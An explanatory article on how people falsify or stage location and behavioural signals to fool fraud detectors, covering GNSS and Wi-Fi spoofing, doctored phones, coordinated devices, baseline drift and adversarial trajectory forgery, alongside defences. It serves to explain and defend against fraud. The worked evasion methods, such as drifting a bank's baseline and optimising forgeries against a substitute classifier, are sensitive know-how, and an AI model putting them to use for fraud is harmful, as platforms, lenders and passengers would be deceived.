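# Manipulation of location and behavioural signals used by automated detectors, and defences against it

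## What do these detectors measure, and why would anyone alter it?

Banks, ride-hailing platforms, insurers, lenders and sanctions monitors judge who looks legitimate from records of movement and device use. They do this with *detectors*, systems that automatically score or flag people, devices, vehicles or ships from recorded data. A *signal* is any quantity a detector relies on, such as a position, a route or a typing rhythm. *Manipulation* is any deliberate change to a signal by someone who wants a better decision. *Spoofing* is manipulation that makes the record differ from what happened, as when a driver sends false coordinates. A driver who parks somewhere else to get a better result from the detector is also manipulating the signal, even though the coordinates are true.

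### From a trip to a decision

Suppose a driver picks up a passenger at an airport and takes her twelve kilometres into town. During the trip, the driver's phone sends the platform a series of fixes, each a pair of coordinates with a time. Phone records often also include an estimate of each fix's uncertainty, as in the Milan data used in *Reconstructing Movement from Sparse Samples* (2026). The fixes, in time order, form a *trajectory*. At this stage, the platform has only these reported locations.

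Software then turns the list into features, the numbers that a detector compares. Speed is the simplest. If two fixes are 400 metres and 30 seconds apart, the car averaged about 13 metres per second, or 48 km/h. *Reconstructing Movement from Sparse Samples* computes speed from straight-line distances and keeps only trajectories that average at least 6 km/h, to exclude pedestrians. Straight lines cut corners, so the sparser the fixes, the more the figure understates the real speed. There is usually an upper limit too. *From Mobile Data to Business Insights* (2026), which describes an analytics system for urban movement data, treats an average above 35 metres per second, or 126 km/h, as a sign of faulty data. The rule is meant to catch measurement errors, but it would also catch a clumsy fake that moves a car across a city in seconds, if the jump is big enough to push the average over the limit.

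*Few Shot Semi-Supervised Learning for Abnormal Stop Detection from Sparse GPS Trajectories* (2025) records a stop when a long-distance coach has zero speed and stays in place for some time. It then looks for departures from the expected place or length, using the average length of past normal stops on that route. A brief pause at very low speed, for example below 5 km/h for under 40 seconds, also counts as abnormal. The feature would be the same whether the cause was an unauthorised pickup or an animal in the road.

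For the route, the platform can ask whether the driver took the long way round to raise the fare. *How to Eliminate Detour Behaviors in E-hailing?* (2019) sorted trips with logistic regression, an old and simple example of a *trained classifier*, meaning a model fitted to past cases whose right answers somebody already knows. Logistic regression multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

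p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Training consists of finding the weights that best separate the known detours from the ordinary trips.

*Anomaly detection* measures how far a case is from what is normal for the whole population or for one person, without using known answers. Grab, a ride-hailing, delivery and payments company in Southeast Asia, describes an algorithm of this kind for detecting false locations. It compares live data from the phone, its sensors and nearby cell towers with the user's past behaviour and flags suspicious deviations. Whereas a classifier is good at finding frauds that resemble old ones, anomaly detection can find new kinds. However, it also flags many honest people who have changed jobs or gone on holiday.

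The platform acts on a score by comparing it with a *threshold*. It pays the driver if the score is below the threshold. If the score is above it, Grab's software may prompt the driver for a fingerprint or face scan, or disable the account. A *false positive* is a legitimate case that the detector flags, and a *false negative* is a manipulated one that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

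Because most trips are honest, even an accurate detector can flag more honest trips than manipulated ones. Suppose 1,000 trips in a million are manipulated, and a detector catches 90% of them while flagging only 1% of honest trips. It flags 900 manipulated trips and 9,990 honest ones, so about eleven flags in twelve are wrong. A stricter threshold might flag only 0.1% of honest trips but catch only 60% of manipulated ones. It would then produce 600 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, and the other 400 manipulated trips would be paid. With error rates like these, it makes sense to investigate a flag further before closing anyone's account.

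### How a phone finds its position

All of this rests on the fixes, so it matters where they come from. Outdoors the main source is a *global navigation satellite system* (GNSS), of which the American GPS is one. Each satellite broadcasts a timed radio signal from a known position in orbit. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Three distances would be enough to fix a point in space if the phone had a perfect clock. It has a cheap quartz one, and an error of a millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 metres. The error is the same for all satellites, though, so it is just one more unknown. As IEEE's *Global Positioning Systems (GPS)* explains, a receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and its clock offset together. In the notation of Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Coordinated Position Falsification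 Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, slightly simplified, the measurement for satellite j is

ρⱼ = ‖p − αⱼ‖ + c·δt + εⱼ

where p is the phone's position, αⱼ the satellite's, c·δt the clock error expressed as a distance, and εⱼ whatever the atmosphere, reflections and noise add. The typical accuracy is about 5 metres. The satellites get nothing back from the phone. Nobody running the satellite system has any record of where the phone was, and a platform that wants the satellite fix has to take it from the phone.

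Indoors and between tall buildings, the phone relies on Wi-Fi and cellular transmitters. It records the identity of each one in range and its *received signal strength indicator* (RSSI), the phone's measurement of how strong that transmitter's signal is. A stronger signal usually means a nearer transmitter. A location service looks up the transmitters' positions and calculates the point that best fits the measurements, giving stronger signals more weight. Liu and Papadimitratos put the accuracy at 10 to 100 metres outdoors and around 5 metres indoors.

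The map of transmitters comes from other people's phones. Google's *How Location Accuracy improves location* explains that many devices report seeing a given Wi-Fi access point shortly after receiving GPS signals, and Google infers that the access point is nearby. Apple collects the positions of hotspots and cell towers from iPhones in a similar way. Wi-Fi positioning is therefore not fully independent of satellites, because it relies on other phones' satellite fixes.

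The crudest source of location data is the internet address. A service can look the address up in a table of regions, or time how long messages take to travel to servers in known places and convert the delay into a rough distance. Both methods have errors of tens or hundreds of kilometres, so they can often tell one country from another but not whether a car is in the airport queue. This source is hard to switch off. According to Apple's *Location Services & Privacy*, apps and websites may still estimate a position from the internet address when the user has turned location services off.

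Most apps never see these sources separately. On Android, a component called the fused location provider combines them with data from the phone's motion sensors and passes the app a single position. Liu and Papadimitratos found that this position stays close to the satellite fix as long as the fix looks geometrically sound, even when the Wi-Fi estimate disagrees. When the satellites drop out, apps fall back on Wi-Fi, often without telling the user. This works well for someone looking for a café, but an app that reads only the fused position misses disagreements between sources, which are useful clues for a fraud analyst. Some banking apps therefore collect satellite, network and internet-address positions separately and check that they agree.

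Ships use a radio system called the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, speed and course, originally to avoid collisions. Coastal stations and satellites collect the broadcasts, which give monitors a track of each voyage as reported by the ship itself.

Other detectors use device-behaviour signals instead of location. These signals describe how somebody handles a phone or computer, such as the rhythm of their typing, the path of the mouse, or the angle at which they hold the screen. A bank can compare them with the account holder's habits, or use them to tell a person from a program. Detectors often combine them with facts about the device itself. Grab's system identifies devices by details such as time zone, browser version and operating system, and checks for signs of tampering.

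### What a false signal is worth

The best-documented cases involve drivers' pay. In August 2024, American prosecutors charged two men with selling doctored phones and apps to more than 800 drivers of one ride-hailing company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Charged in Multi-Million Dollar Scheme to Defraud Rideshare Customers*, the drivers could appear to be in areas with surge pricing, where fares rise with demand, and could hold places in queues where they were not present. The scheme ran for almost six years, and the drivers earned more than $40 million, or roughly $50,000 each. This is what they earned while using the phones, not the profit from faking their location, and the phones also showed them destinations and fares before they accepted a ride. Both men pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy and were sentenced to two years, according to a news report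 that GDELT Cloud logged in May 2026.

Sixth Tone's *Fare Play* (2025) reports that illicit software in China added 30 to 80 yuan ($4 to $11) to a ride, and that one seller charged 1,000 yuan for a phone with everything installed. At those rates, a driver would recover the cost of the phone in 13 to 34 rides. Didi, China's largest ride-hailing platform, blocked more than 200 cheating tools in 2023 and banned over 1,000 drivers for repeated violations. *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks for Fraud Detection* (2025) also describes wholly fictitious rides, invented to collect fares and incentive payments.

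Nobody can say with much confidence how common this manipulation is. Figures for arrests and bans include only people who were caught. Grab cites a survey of 600 Southeast Asian businesses in which seven in ten had encountered online fraud within a year. But Grab commissioned the survey and sells anti-fraud software, and the question covered all kinds of online fraud.

Users of other services may alter these signals to gain access or pay less. Netflix uses location to enforce its regional catalogues. Scooter companies use it to determine where a customer may ride and what the ride costs, and some public transport systems charge by the distance the phone appears to have travelled. Haulage is vulnerable in the same way as taxis, and Sixth Tone reports that cheating software has already spread to freight, express parcels and food delivery. A cargo owner who tracks a lorry by its driver's phone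 learns of an unscheduled stop only if the phone reports it. Some lenders, in Kenya for instance, score applicants without a credit history by how they use their phones, which gives applicants a financial reason to change their phone habits. The stakes are larger at sea, where a tanker that hides a call at a sanctioned port can sell oil that it otherwise could not.

Whether a bank's customer wants its location checks to work depends on what the bank is checking. Revolut, an app-based bank, compares the location of a customer's phone with that of an in-person card payment, which helps the customer if a thief has copied her card. But she may have a reason to fake her location when the bank uses it to check her own claims, such as where she lives. Patel (2026), in *Banks turn to location intelligence as fraudsters run out of places to hide*, writes that fraudsters can forge documents but "cannot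 forge reality". Even if that is true, the bank relies on coordinates sent by a phone, and the 800 drivers faked those without much trouble.

### Why past behaviour misleads

Those drivers had two advantages over the platform, and most of the difficulty in this field comes from one or the other. The first is that the person being judged often controls the device that reports the data. Some of the manufacturer's security restrictions had been removed from the drivers' phones, so the platform's app was running on a device that someone else had altered. False data can enter there or at other points on the way to the platform.

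The other advantage is that engineers fit a detector to behaviour from a period when people had little reason to change it. Once pay or credit depends on the score, people have a reason, and the old patterns start to disappear. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when somebody uses it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Grab reports that professional groups with racks of phones and false locations disguise themselves as normal users of its service, which makes them much harder to pick out with fixed rules.

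Changed behaviour harms a detector more when the signal is only correlated with the outcome than when it causes the outcome. Speeding causes crashes, so if an insurer charges for speeding and a driver slows down to save money, his score improves and his risk falls. A lender, by contrast, might score applicants on whether they make calls at regular hours, because people who do so tend to repay, probably because they have steady jobs. An applicant who hears about this can start calling her sister at nine every evening and raise her score without any change in her income. Once enough applicants do the same, the lender can learn very little from the signal.

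Measuring only behaviour that causes the outcome helps a detector when people change their conduct, but not when they spoof the data. A forged speed log prevents no crashes, however dangerous speeding is, so an insurer also needs some reason to believe the log.

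## Where can a signal be altered on its way to the detector?

When a platform infers from a driver's coordinates that the driver is waiting at the airport, it assumes that the phone received genuine satellite broadcasts and calculated its position from them without tampering, and that the app passed the result on unchanged. It also assumes that the account belongs to the person using it, and that this person was with the phone and was there to pick up passengers. Manipulation can break any of these assumptions, and most defences protect only one or two of them.

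The table sorts manipulation by the point where it enters. The costs are rough, and real schemes often combine several rows.

| Point of entry | What the actor must control | Cost | Usual trace | Defence it sidesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conduct | Their own movements, or who carries the phone | Time, fuel or a helper's wages, every time | Little in the data; sometimes a trip with no sensible purpose | Every check that the data are genuine |
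| Radio | A transmitter near the receiver | Low for jamming or imitating Wi-Fi, higher for satellites | Jumps in reception, sources that disagree | Checks on the phone and app, which are intact |
| Device software | The operating system or the app | About 1,000 yuan ($140) for a ready-made phone in China | Signs of tampering, conflict with other people's records | Authentication of satellite broadcasts |
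| Network route | A relay in the desired place | A few dollars a month | An address that belongs to a hosting company, extra delay | Regional blocks based on internet address |
| Claimed identity | Somebody else's account, login or papers | One successful phishing email | A new device, changed contact details, a complaint from the real owner | Location checks, since the position may be true |
| Silence | The off switch, or a jammer | Almost nothing | A gap in the record | Every check on the content of the data |
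| Many coordinated devices | Dozens of phones or accounts | Second-hand phones and labour | Devices that start, stop and move together | Rules that judge one device at a time |
| Learning data | A share of the records used for training | Patience | Slow drift | Thresholds based on recent behaviour |

*Manipulation cost* is the money, time or inconvenience it takes to change a signal by a given amount. This cost rises with distance if a driver actually travels, but not if the driver fakes the trip with a doctored phone. Once the phone has been doctored, faking a move of 50 kilometres is no harder than faking one of 50 metres.

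### True data about staged conduct

In February 2020 Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, published *Google Maps Hacks*, a video in which he pulls a handcart of 99 second-hand smartphones, all running Google Maps, through the city's streets. As he walked, the map changed the street from green to red, the colour for a traffic jam, although it had almost no cars on it.

Google estimates traffic partly from the speeds of phones on the road. Its exact method is not public, but a simple average is enough to see the problem. If three cars with one phone each drive down a street at 50 km/h, the average is 50. Add 99 phones at a walking pace of 5 km/h and it becomes

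(3 × 50 + 99 × 5) / 102 ≈ 6.3 km/h

which looks like a bad jam.

Weckert's phones were real, ran unaltered software, and correctly reported their location and speed. Google wrongly inferred that phones moving slowly along a road were in slow cars. Every phone in the cart would have passed *attestation*, in which a device provides a cryptographically signed statement about the hardware and software it is running. Google said at the time that it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries but could not yet identify wagons.

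The video shows that the trick is possible, but because it is an artwork, it doesn't establish how few phones would be enough or how often the trick would work. Google could respond by counting phones that move in lockstep as one vehicle, which would bring the average in the example back up to about 39 km/h. This would do little harm to honest users, since a full bus is also one vehicle. But 99 people who agreed to walk down the road separately, each with a phone, would still lower the average, and there would be very little evidence of manipulation to detect.

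Spoofing and staged conduct call for different defences. Spoofing creates a record of an event that did not happen, so a good enough check could in principle find evidence that the record is false. A better receiver or a signed record would only confirm staged conduct, because the recorded event did happen.

Changing one's behaviour to get a better result is sometimes no problem for whoever runs the detector. Suppose two drivers want the higher fares downtown. One sends false coordinates from home, and the other drives there. The platform raised fares because it was short of drivers downtown, so the second driver's change of behaviour gives it what it wanted.

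When conduct is only a proxy for what the detector's owner cares about, someone can mislead the detector by changing the conduct itself. For example, a loan applicant who wants to appear to live in a better district could leave a spare phone at a friend's flat overnight. The phone's location record would pass any authenticity check because the phone really is in the flat. Patel's remark that fraudsters cannot forge reality overlooks this case, in which they arrange real events for the phone to record accurately.

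Having someone else carry the device is a borderline case between the two, because the recorded trajectory is accurate for the phone but not for its owner. An insurer that scores driving through a customer's phone gets no data on trips for which he leaves it at home, and if a cautious relative takes it on a drive, the insurer scores the relative instead. A face scan confirms only that the owner has the phone at that moment, so the insurer would have to request scans repeatedly, and drivers cannot safely complete them on a motorway.

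### False data from the air, the phone and the network

Civilian satellite broadcasts are faint when they reach the ground, and their format is public, so a nearby transmitter can send a stronger imitation that the receiver will follow. An attacker can first jam the genuine broadcasts with noise, so that the receiver loses them and picks up the false ones when it searches again. A less abrupt method is to start with the imitation aligned with the genuine broadcasts, slowly raise its power, and then shift the receiver's calculated position away from the true one. In June 2013, engineering students from the University of Texas at Austin did this aboard a yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, and altered its course.

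Authentication solves part of this problem. Galileo, the European satellite system, has offered signed navigation messages since July 2025, and a receiver that checks the signatures can reject invented messages. However, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) point out in *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* that an attacker can still record genuine broadcasts and retransmit them. This is a form of *replay*, which means submitting a genuine recording as if it were new. They add that few receivers support authentication yet. Authentication also doesn't prevent jamming.

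Wi-Fi signals are easier to imitate than satellite signals. An access point regularly announces its identity, and a phone accepts the announcement without proof of who sent it. These announcements don't need the precise timing that satellite broadcasts do, so a recording from across town works well. In controlled tests, Liu and Papadimitratos used cheap equipment to change phones' reported positions by jamming satellite signals and replaying Wi-Fi announcements from elsewhere.

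They assume that the attacker knows where the phone really is and can attack any kind of radio source it uses, but cannot silence every genuine transmitter at once. They also assume that trying to do so would cause an outage that people would notice. This seems reasonable in a city. The main trace of the attack is then the few genuine signals that still get through, because they disagree with the false ones.

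False data can also enter after the receiver has calculated the position. If the driver controls the phone's software, the phone can send a different position from the correct one its receiver calculated. This needs no transmitter and affects nobody nearby. Signed satellite messages don't prevent it, because the false position never came from a satellite. The altered phones in the American ride-hailing case worked this way. Sometimes an actor can do without the phone and use a program to send the messages the app would have sent, with a generated route. Attestation is meant for this class of manipulation and can expose altered software. However, an unaltered phone that is receiving false broadcasts will still pass attestation, and satellite authentication is needed to detect those.

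Liu and Papadimitratos describe "ghost drivers", who use false positions to get the platform to assign them passengers. A ghost driver never reaches the passenger, but pretends to pick her up and charges her for the ride. The platform can check the supposed trip against the positions of the passenger's phone, which do not match because she is still waiting. This check works only if the passenger is independent of the driver. When a driver invents the whole ride, as some do, the same person may control both phones, so the two records can agree perfectly.

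A simpler way to mislead a service that relies on the internet address is to send traffic through a relay in another country, so that the service sees the relay's address. In some set-ups, timing can reveal the relay. Data in optical fibre travel at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so a distance of 5,000 kilometres between phone and relay adds at least 50 milliseconds to every round trip that reaches the phone. But if the relay answers the timing messages itself, the service measures only the delay to the relay. The service can still check whether the address belongs to a hosting company, but this is weak evidence because traffic from employees who work through a company network looks much the same.

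### Deceivers and victims

A driver who fakes his own position wants the false data to get through, but a ship's captain whose receiver picks up someone else's false broadcasts does not. Although the same transmitter could produce both records, only the captain can be expected to help.

The victim has every reason to help detect the attack. She has not tampered with her phone, so the platform can trust its motion sensors and attestation, and she would welcome a warning. Liu and Papadimitratos give the example of a taxi driver who manipulates the positions that nearby phones calculate so that he can take a passenger somewhere she did not ask to go. She would get no hint from her phone, because it falls back on Wi-Fi positioning without notifying her. A warning would help protect her, but a driver who had set up the attack himself would learn from it at most that the attack was working.

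Data from a device is much weaker evidence when the device's user is the one deceiving the platform, because the user may control whatever produces the data. The platform then needs evidence from a source the user does not control, such as the passenger's phone, a cell tower or a toll gate.

Confusing the two also leads to false accusations. In June 2017 about twenty ships in the Black Sea reported positions miles from where they were, most likely because somebody was broadcasting false satellite signals. A monitor who saw only the ships' AIS tracks could have suspected them of *self-spoofing*, or falsifying their own AIS positions. Simultaneous errors on so many ships in one area are good evidence of outside interference, although a dishonest captain can also use such interference to hide self-spoofing.

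Freight adds a third arrangement. The tracker may belong to the cargo's owner, who wants accurate readings, but it travels with a truck driver who may not. A driver who wants to deceive the owner has physical control of the device for days.

### The 2026 thefts of data-centre freight

Thieves in the United States have stolen a lot of computer equipment on its way to data centres. According to *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026), NBC News identified about two dozen such thefts since 2025, with losses of more than $100 million since June 2026 alone. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a figure of over $150 million for a longer period from Overhaul, which sells cargo monitoring and so benefits from concern about theft.

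In one case NBC reported, a truck was taking a $10 million server rack to Texas when another driver rammed the escort vehicle, someone manipulated a GPS tracker, and the rack disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, also based on the NBC report, lists GPS spoofing among the thieves' methods, so the tracker probably gave false coordinates rather than going dead.

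False coordinates were a small part of that scheme. They can give the thieves time, because a dispatcher who sees the truck on its planned route has no reason to call the police. But the thieves still had to know which truck carried the rack, get rid of the escort, take the truck somewhere private and unload it. The theft of a load bound for a data-centre campus in Georgia followed the same pattern, and Wilkins mentions no false coordinates in that case. Somebody rammed the unmarked police car escorting the trailer, and the trailer turned up in a lot a few days later without its $13 million of equipment.

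TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) describes two more crashes, both in California. After each, the truck kept going without its escort and never arrived, and nobody has found the drivers or the equipment. Three people in freight security suspect that the drivers were involved. If so, the thieves had little need to deceive a tracker from outside. The evidence is thin. The consultant who described the crashes withheld details that would have let reporters verify them, citing continuing investigations. Overhaul issued an alert in June about what is probably one of these crashes, and Truck News' *Security firm warns of new tactic targeting escort-protected shipments* (2026) reports that investigators had not yet confirmed that the crash and the theft were connected.

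Many cargo thieves get freight by pretending to be someone else, without using force or false coordinates. TechSpot reports that they commonly start by using phishing to break into a real trucking company's email. They can then accept a load in the company's name, and the shipper hands over the goods willingly. Overhaul's count of deceptive pickups rose 31% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Cargo theft dips in Q1, but fraud schemes surge, report says* (2026). Verisk (2026), whose CargoNet business records cargo thefts, warns that criminals are also taking over companies' internet-based phone systems. A shipper who calls the carrier's real number to check could then reach the thief.

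Location data don't protect against this, since a tracker can accurately report the position of an impostor's truck. Accurate data can also help thieves who gain access to the tracking system, at least until they have found the truck. Carrier Management (2026), in its coverage of a report by the vehicle-tracking company Geotab, quotes a warning that criminals log in to fleet-tracking portals with stolen passwords and spoof GPS to hide diversions.

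An unsolved case from Oakland may be of this kind. On August 29, 2026, a truck with a food transport company's logo collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware, reportedly worth $11.4 million, for delivery to Fort Worth. It stopped several times for hours at a time, and investigators lost its trail in San Bernardino County, Southern California. Brink (2026) notes in *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas* that the authorities have not established whether anyone impersonated a carrier. The victim reported the crime on September 13, fifteen days after the pickup. Stop detectors look for long stops like these, but the warning is useful only if somebody is watching the truck at the time.

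Thieves can also block a tracker's signal. Sociedad Noticias' *Robo de carga en México* (2026) reports that jammers are making it harder to follow stolen trucks in Mexico, and that pairing GPS with a separate radio-frequency system gives owners another way to find them. This helps owners recover a truck after its signal is lost, but deciding which signal losses deserve a response is much harder.

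Suppose each truck in a fleet of 10,000 loses its signal for fifteen minutes once a week because of a tunnel, a mountain or a flat battery. If every gap raised an alarm, the fleet would have 10,000 false alarms a week. Overhaul counted 574 cargo thefts of every kind in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, or about 44 a week, so nearly all the alarms would be false even if every thief in the country used a jammer on this one fleet. A monitor therefore has to narrow the rule, for example to gaps that begin near an unplanned stop or soon after an escort loses contact. Ships that go silent pose the same problem. If monitors ignored gaps altogether, switching off the device would be the easiest form of manipulation.

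### Many devices, and the data a detector learns from

*Sybil devices* are many fake devices or accounts that one actor runs to look like independent users. Weckert's phones come close to this, although they were real and nobody claimed they had separate owners. The racks of phones that Grab reports are a clearer case. Each phone in a rack may behave much like an ordinary customer's, so a detector that judges phones one by one can pass them all. To detect them, it has to compare many accounts at once and look for what they have in common.

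Coordination also strengthens weak forms of manipulation. One driver who switches off his app achieves nothing, but if every driver waiting at an airport does so at once, the platform detects a shortage and may raise the fare. The drivers have sent no false coordinates, and each is entitled to stop work. The platform might notice that they all return a few minutes later, after the fare has risen.

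A large enough group of devices can also change what the detector classifies as normal. This matters most when the detector, or the map it relies on, is continually updated with new records. Liu and Papadimitratos point out that if a phone is receiving false satellite broadcasts and its owner shares location data, the provider will use the false position to build its map of Wi-Fi and cell transmitters. The map could then place an access point in the wrong town, and a phone that later relied on it would get its own position wrong even with no attacker nearby. They also note that people can submit false reports to such crowd-sourced data without visiting the place.

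Fraud detectors have a similar weakness because the platform usually labels unquestioned trips as honest. When engineers retrain the classifier, each manipulated trip that went undetected can become an example of honest driving. Investigating a random sample of unflagged trips would correct some of these errors, but it would mostly bother honest drivers.

Anomaly detection with a moving baseline is open to a slower approach. Suppose a bank keeps a running estimate b of where a customer's phone usually spends the night, measured in kilometres along a line from her registered address, and updates it after each night's position x:

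b_new = 0.95 b + 0.05 x

The bank flags any night on which the reported position x is more than 2 kilometres from the baseline b. If somebody reports a position just under 2 kilometres beyond the current baseline every night, each report passes, and the baseline moves about 100 metres a night (5% of 2 kilometres). After 100 nights it has moved about 10 kilometres. The bank would have flagged a report from that distance on the first night.

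The calculation gives the same result whether the person falsifies the positions or actually carries the phone a little further each evening, though carrying it takes much more effort. The bank can defend itself by comparing the current value of b with its value six months earlier. That comparison would also flag every customer who has moved house, so the bank needs another way to confirm a new address.

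## Can a forged journey pass as a real one?

The bank in the last example checks one position a night. A ride-hailing platform may receive a position every second, so a driver who invents a ten-minute trip has to supply 600 of them. Each pair of consecutive positions implies a speed and a direction, and the platform can check every pair.

### Why crude fakes fail

Impossible speed is the easiest mistake to catch, and unnatural smoothness is slightly harder. If a forger copies a route from a navigation service and spaces the location fixes evenly along it, the resulting car never brakes, takes corners at full speed and follows the mapped line of the road exactly.

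Adding random noise creates a different problem, because it can make the forged speed too erratic. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Trajectory Forgery and Detection in Location-Based Services*, recorded 1,000 position fixes at one spot and found a typical error of about half a metre. Suppose the forger adds a fresh error of that size to every fix of a walk at 1.4 metres per second, with one fix per second. Successive errors differ by about 0.7 metres, so the walker's apparent speed jumps by around half its value every second. Real satellite errors change more slowly and tend to shift a whole stretch of the walk to one side, which leaves the speed roughly right.

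A platform can also measure how far each location fix lies from the nearest road, which exposes a car that crosses a park or a river. Turns can reveal a forgery too. Tankers normally turn smoothly, but *Towards Physics-informed Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Trajectories* (Sharma, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes an oil tanker, the Cathay Phoenix, whose broadcasts showed frequent abrupt turns within a small area while it was actually loading oil at a Russian port.

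Sharma and colleagues' detector uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn noise back into realistic data. It adds noise to a submitted trajectory, rebuilds it under limits on quantities such as speed and turning, and flags it if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. A trajectory that resembles the training data should change little. But the researchers also use the model to generate trajectories, so a forger with a similar model could produce trips that obey the same physical limits.

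Replaying an old trip avoids all these mistakes, because the speeds, turns and errors are real. It still fails, because the platform has kept the old trip and can detect that the new one is identical.

### The attack by Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues asked what a forger would have to do to avoid all these mistakes at once. They required that the motion features, such as speed, acceleration and stopping time, be indistinguishable from those of real trips, and that the route make sense on a map as a way to walk, cycle or drive between the two ends. They assumed that the forger controls the phone's software and that the platform has only the uploaded data as evidence.

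The forger meets the first requirement by training his own detector. Yang and colleagues took 50,000 real trajectories, each with 400 positions recorded one second apart, from the volunteer-built map OpenStreetMap. They also collected 30,000 routes in Nanjing from a navigation service. They made crude fakes by adding noise to trajectories from both sets. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, to tell the fakes from the real trips, and it did so very accurately.

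They then used this network to make *adversarial examples*, inputs altered by optimisation so that a trained model misclassifies them. A program works out how a small shift in each position would change the network's score, moves the positions slightly in the direction that looks more real, and repeats. Left to itself, the program might push the car off the road, so the quantity it minimises has a second term:

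loss = λ · L(T′) + DTW(T, T′)

Here T′ is the forgery and T is a reference route. L is the classification error, which is large while the network still classifies T′ as fake, and λ sets the weight of that error. DTW is the *dynamic time warping* distance between the two trajectories.

Dynamic time warping compares two sequences that follow the same course at different speeds. Suppose two cars drive down the same street and report these positions, in metres from the start:

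- Car A: 0, 10, 20, 30
- Car B: 0, 10, 10, 20, 30

Cars A and B follow the same route, but B waits for one tick at a crossing. If we compare their fixes one by one, the third fixes are 10 metres apart, and so are the fourth. Dynamic time warping can match one fix to several, as long as the matches stay in time order. It matches both of B's fixes at 10 metres to A's single fix there, so the distance between the journeys is zero. A forger can therefore add a plausible stop with little effect on the distance, but leaving the road increases it a lot.

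If the forger has never made the trip, the reference comes from a navigation service. If he has, he can use his own earlier recording, but then a small distance is no longer always good. Yang and colleagues walked the same 200-metre route 50 times and found that even the most similar recordings were about 1.2 metres apart on this measure. The figures for cycling and driving were 1.5 and 1.4 metres. A "new" trip that is closer than this to an old one looks like a replay. They therefore replaced the distance term with

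max { D, 2(m + δ) − D }

where D is the warping distance, m is the minimum distance between honest repeats and δ is a small margin. With m = 1.2 and δ = 0.1, a forgery at D = 2.0 scores 2.0 and one at D = 0.5 scores 2.1. The lowest possible score is 1.3, at D = 1.3. The program therefore settles just outside the distance at which the copy would look suspicious, and no further out, since a larger distance risks a route that makes no sense on the map.

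A platform could raise the minimum distance between journeys, but this would wrongly flag more honest commuters. Fifty walks give 1,225 pairs to compare, whereas 500 commutes give almost 125,000, and the closest of those pairs is likely to be less than 1.2 metres apart. Even the existing threshold might flag some people who take the same route to work every day.

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 forgeries from earlier trips and 1,000 from navigation routes, and all of them evaded the network used for the optimisation. They then tried three other classifiers. One used decision trees with summary features such as speed and acceleration. The other two were recurrent networks with a different input format or an extra layer. They report that, overall, more than 92% of forgeries evaded the motion classifiers. Leading commercial trajectory services accepted every forgery, though these were general-purpose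 products for app developers, and a ride-hailing company's fraud team may well run stricter checks.

The researchers also recorded 5,000 one-minute trips in each of three commercial areas, one for walking, one for cycling and one for driving. They used these 15,000 trips to test a countermeasure based on Wi-Fi signal strength, not to test the motion classifiers. They proposed the countermeasure because they had concluded that positions alone cannot expose such forgeries. The experiment does not establish this, because all four classifiers were trained to separate real trips from crude fakes, and none was trained on carefully made ones.

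### Why a home-made detector can stand in for the real one

A forger who doesn't know the platform's classifier can still benefit from practising on a *substitute model*, a classifier of his own. Pedestrians and drivers behave in broadly similar ways in public and private data, so two classifiers trained to recognise real trips tend to rely on similar clues. If the forger removes the clues that expose a fake trip to his own model, the trip will often get past the platform's model too. Forgers can apply the same principle to typing and mouse movement.

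An experiment with a robot arm suggests that the substitute can sometimes be quite rough. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) tests a check that two data channels agree. An attacker who knows the constant that links the channels can change both consistently. The check's statistic then stays at its normal value of 0.145° for false movements from 0.05° to 0.80°. Even an estimate within 10% of the constant weakened detection substantially, and an attacker could get one from a public dataset. This case is easy because the attacker needs only one number. A trajectory classifier may have millions of parameters, and nobody can say in advance how close a substitute has to be.

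Transfer should fail when the platform relies on information missing from the forger's data. Suppose an accident has slowed traffic on a bridge, and every other car took twelve minutes to cross. A forged trip that crosses in two minutes is wrong however natural its braking looks, and the forger can't learn about the delay from a ten-year-old public dataset. The platform can also detect a forgery using the driver's own history or confirmed frauds it has never published. The transfer test by Yang and colleagues didn't cover these cases, because it changed the type of model but used the same or similar training data.

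A forger without a good substitute can still learn from the platform's decisions. *DTP-Attack* (2026) describes an attack that needs only a model's final output. It starts with an altered trajectory that already has the desired effect, then moves it closer to the original in small steps along the edge of the region where the attack works. The target was software that predicts where nearby cars will go, not a fraud detector. Against a ride-hailing platform, each step would mean submitting another trip, and a driver who submitted hundreds of odd trips would probably lose the account before succeeding. Someone with many disposable accounts could continue for longer.

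### Synthetic journeys in 2025 and 2026

Research with a different purpose has probably made forgery easier since then. Real movement data are expensive to collect and reveal a lot about people, so researchers build generators that produce artificial trajectories with similar statistics. In *Synthetic Human Mobility Data Generation*, Pang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) review methods ranging from simulated populations to deep neural networks and agents built on large language models. They find that few methods automatically generate meaningful behaviour for a realistic population, and that even fewer also keep the trajectories feasible.

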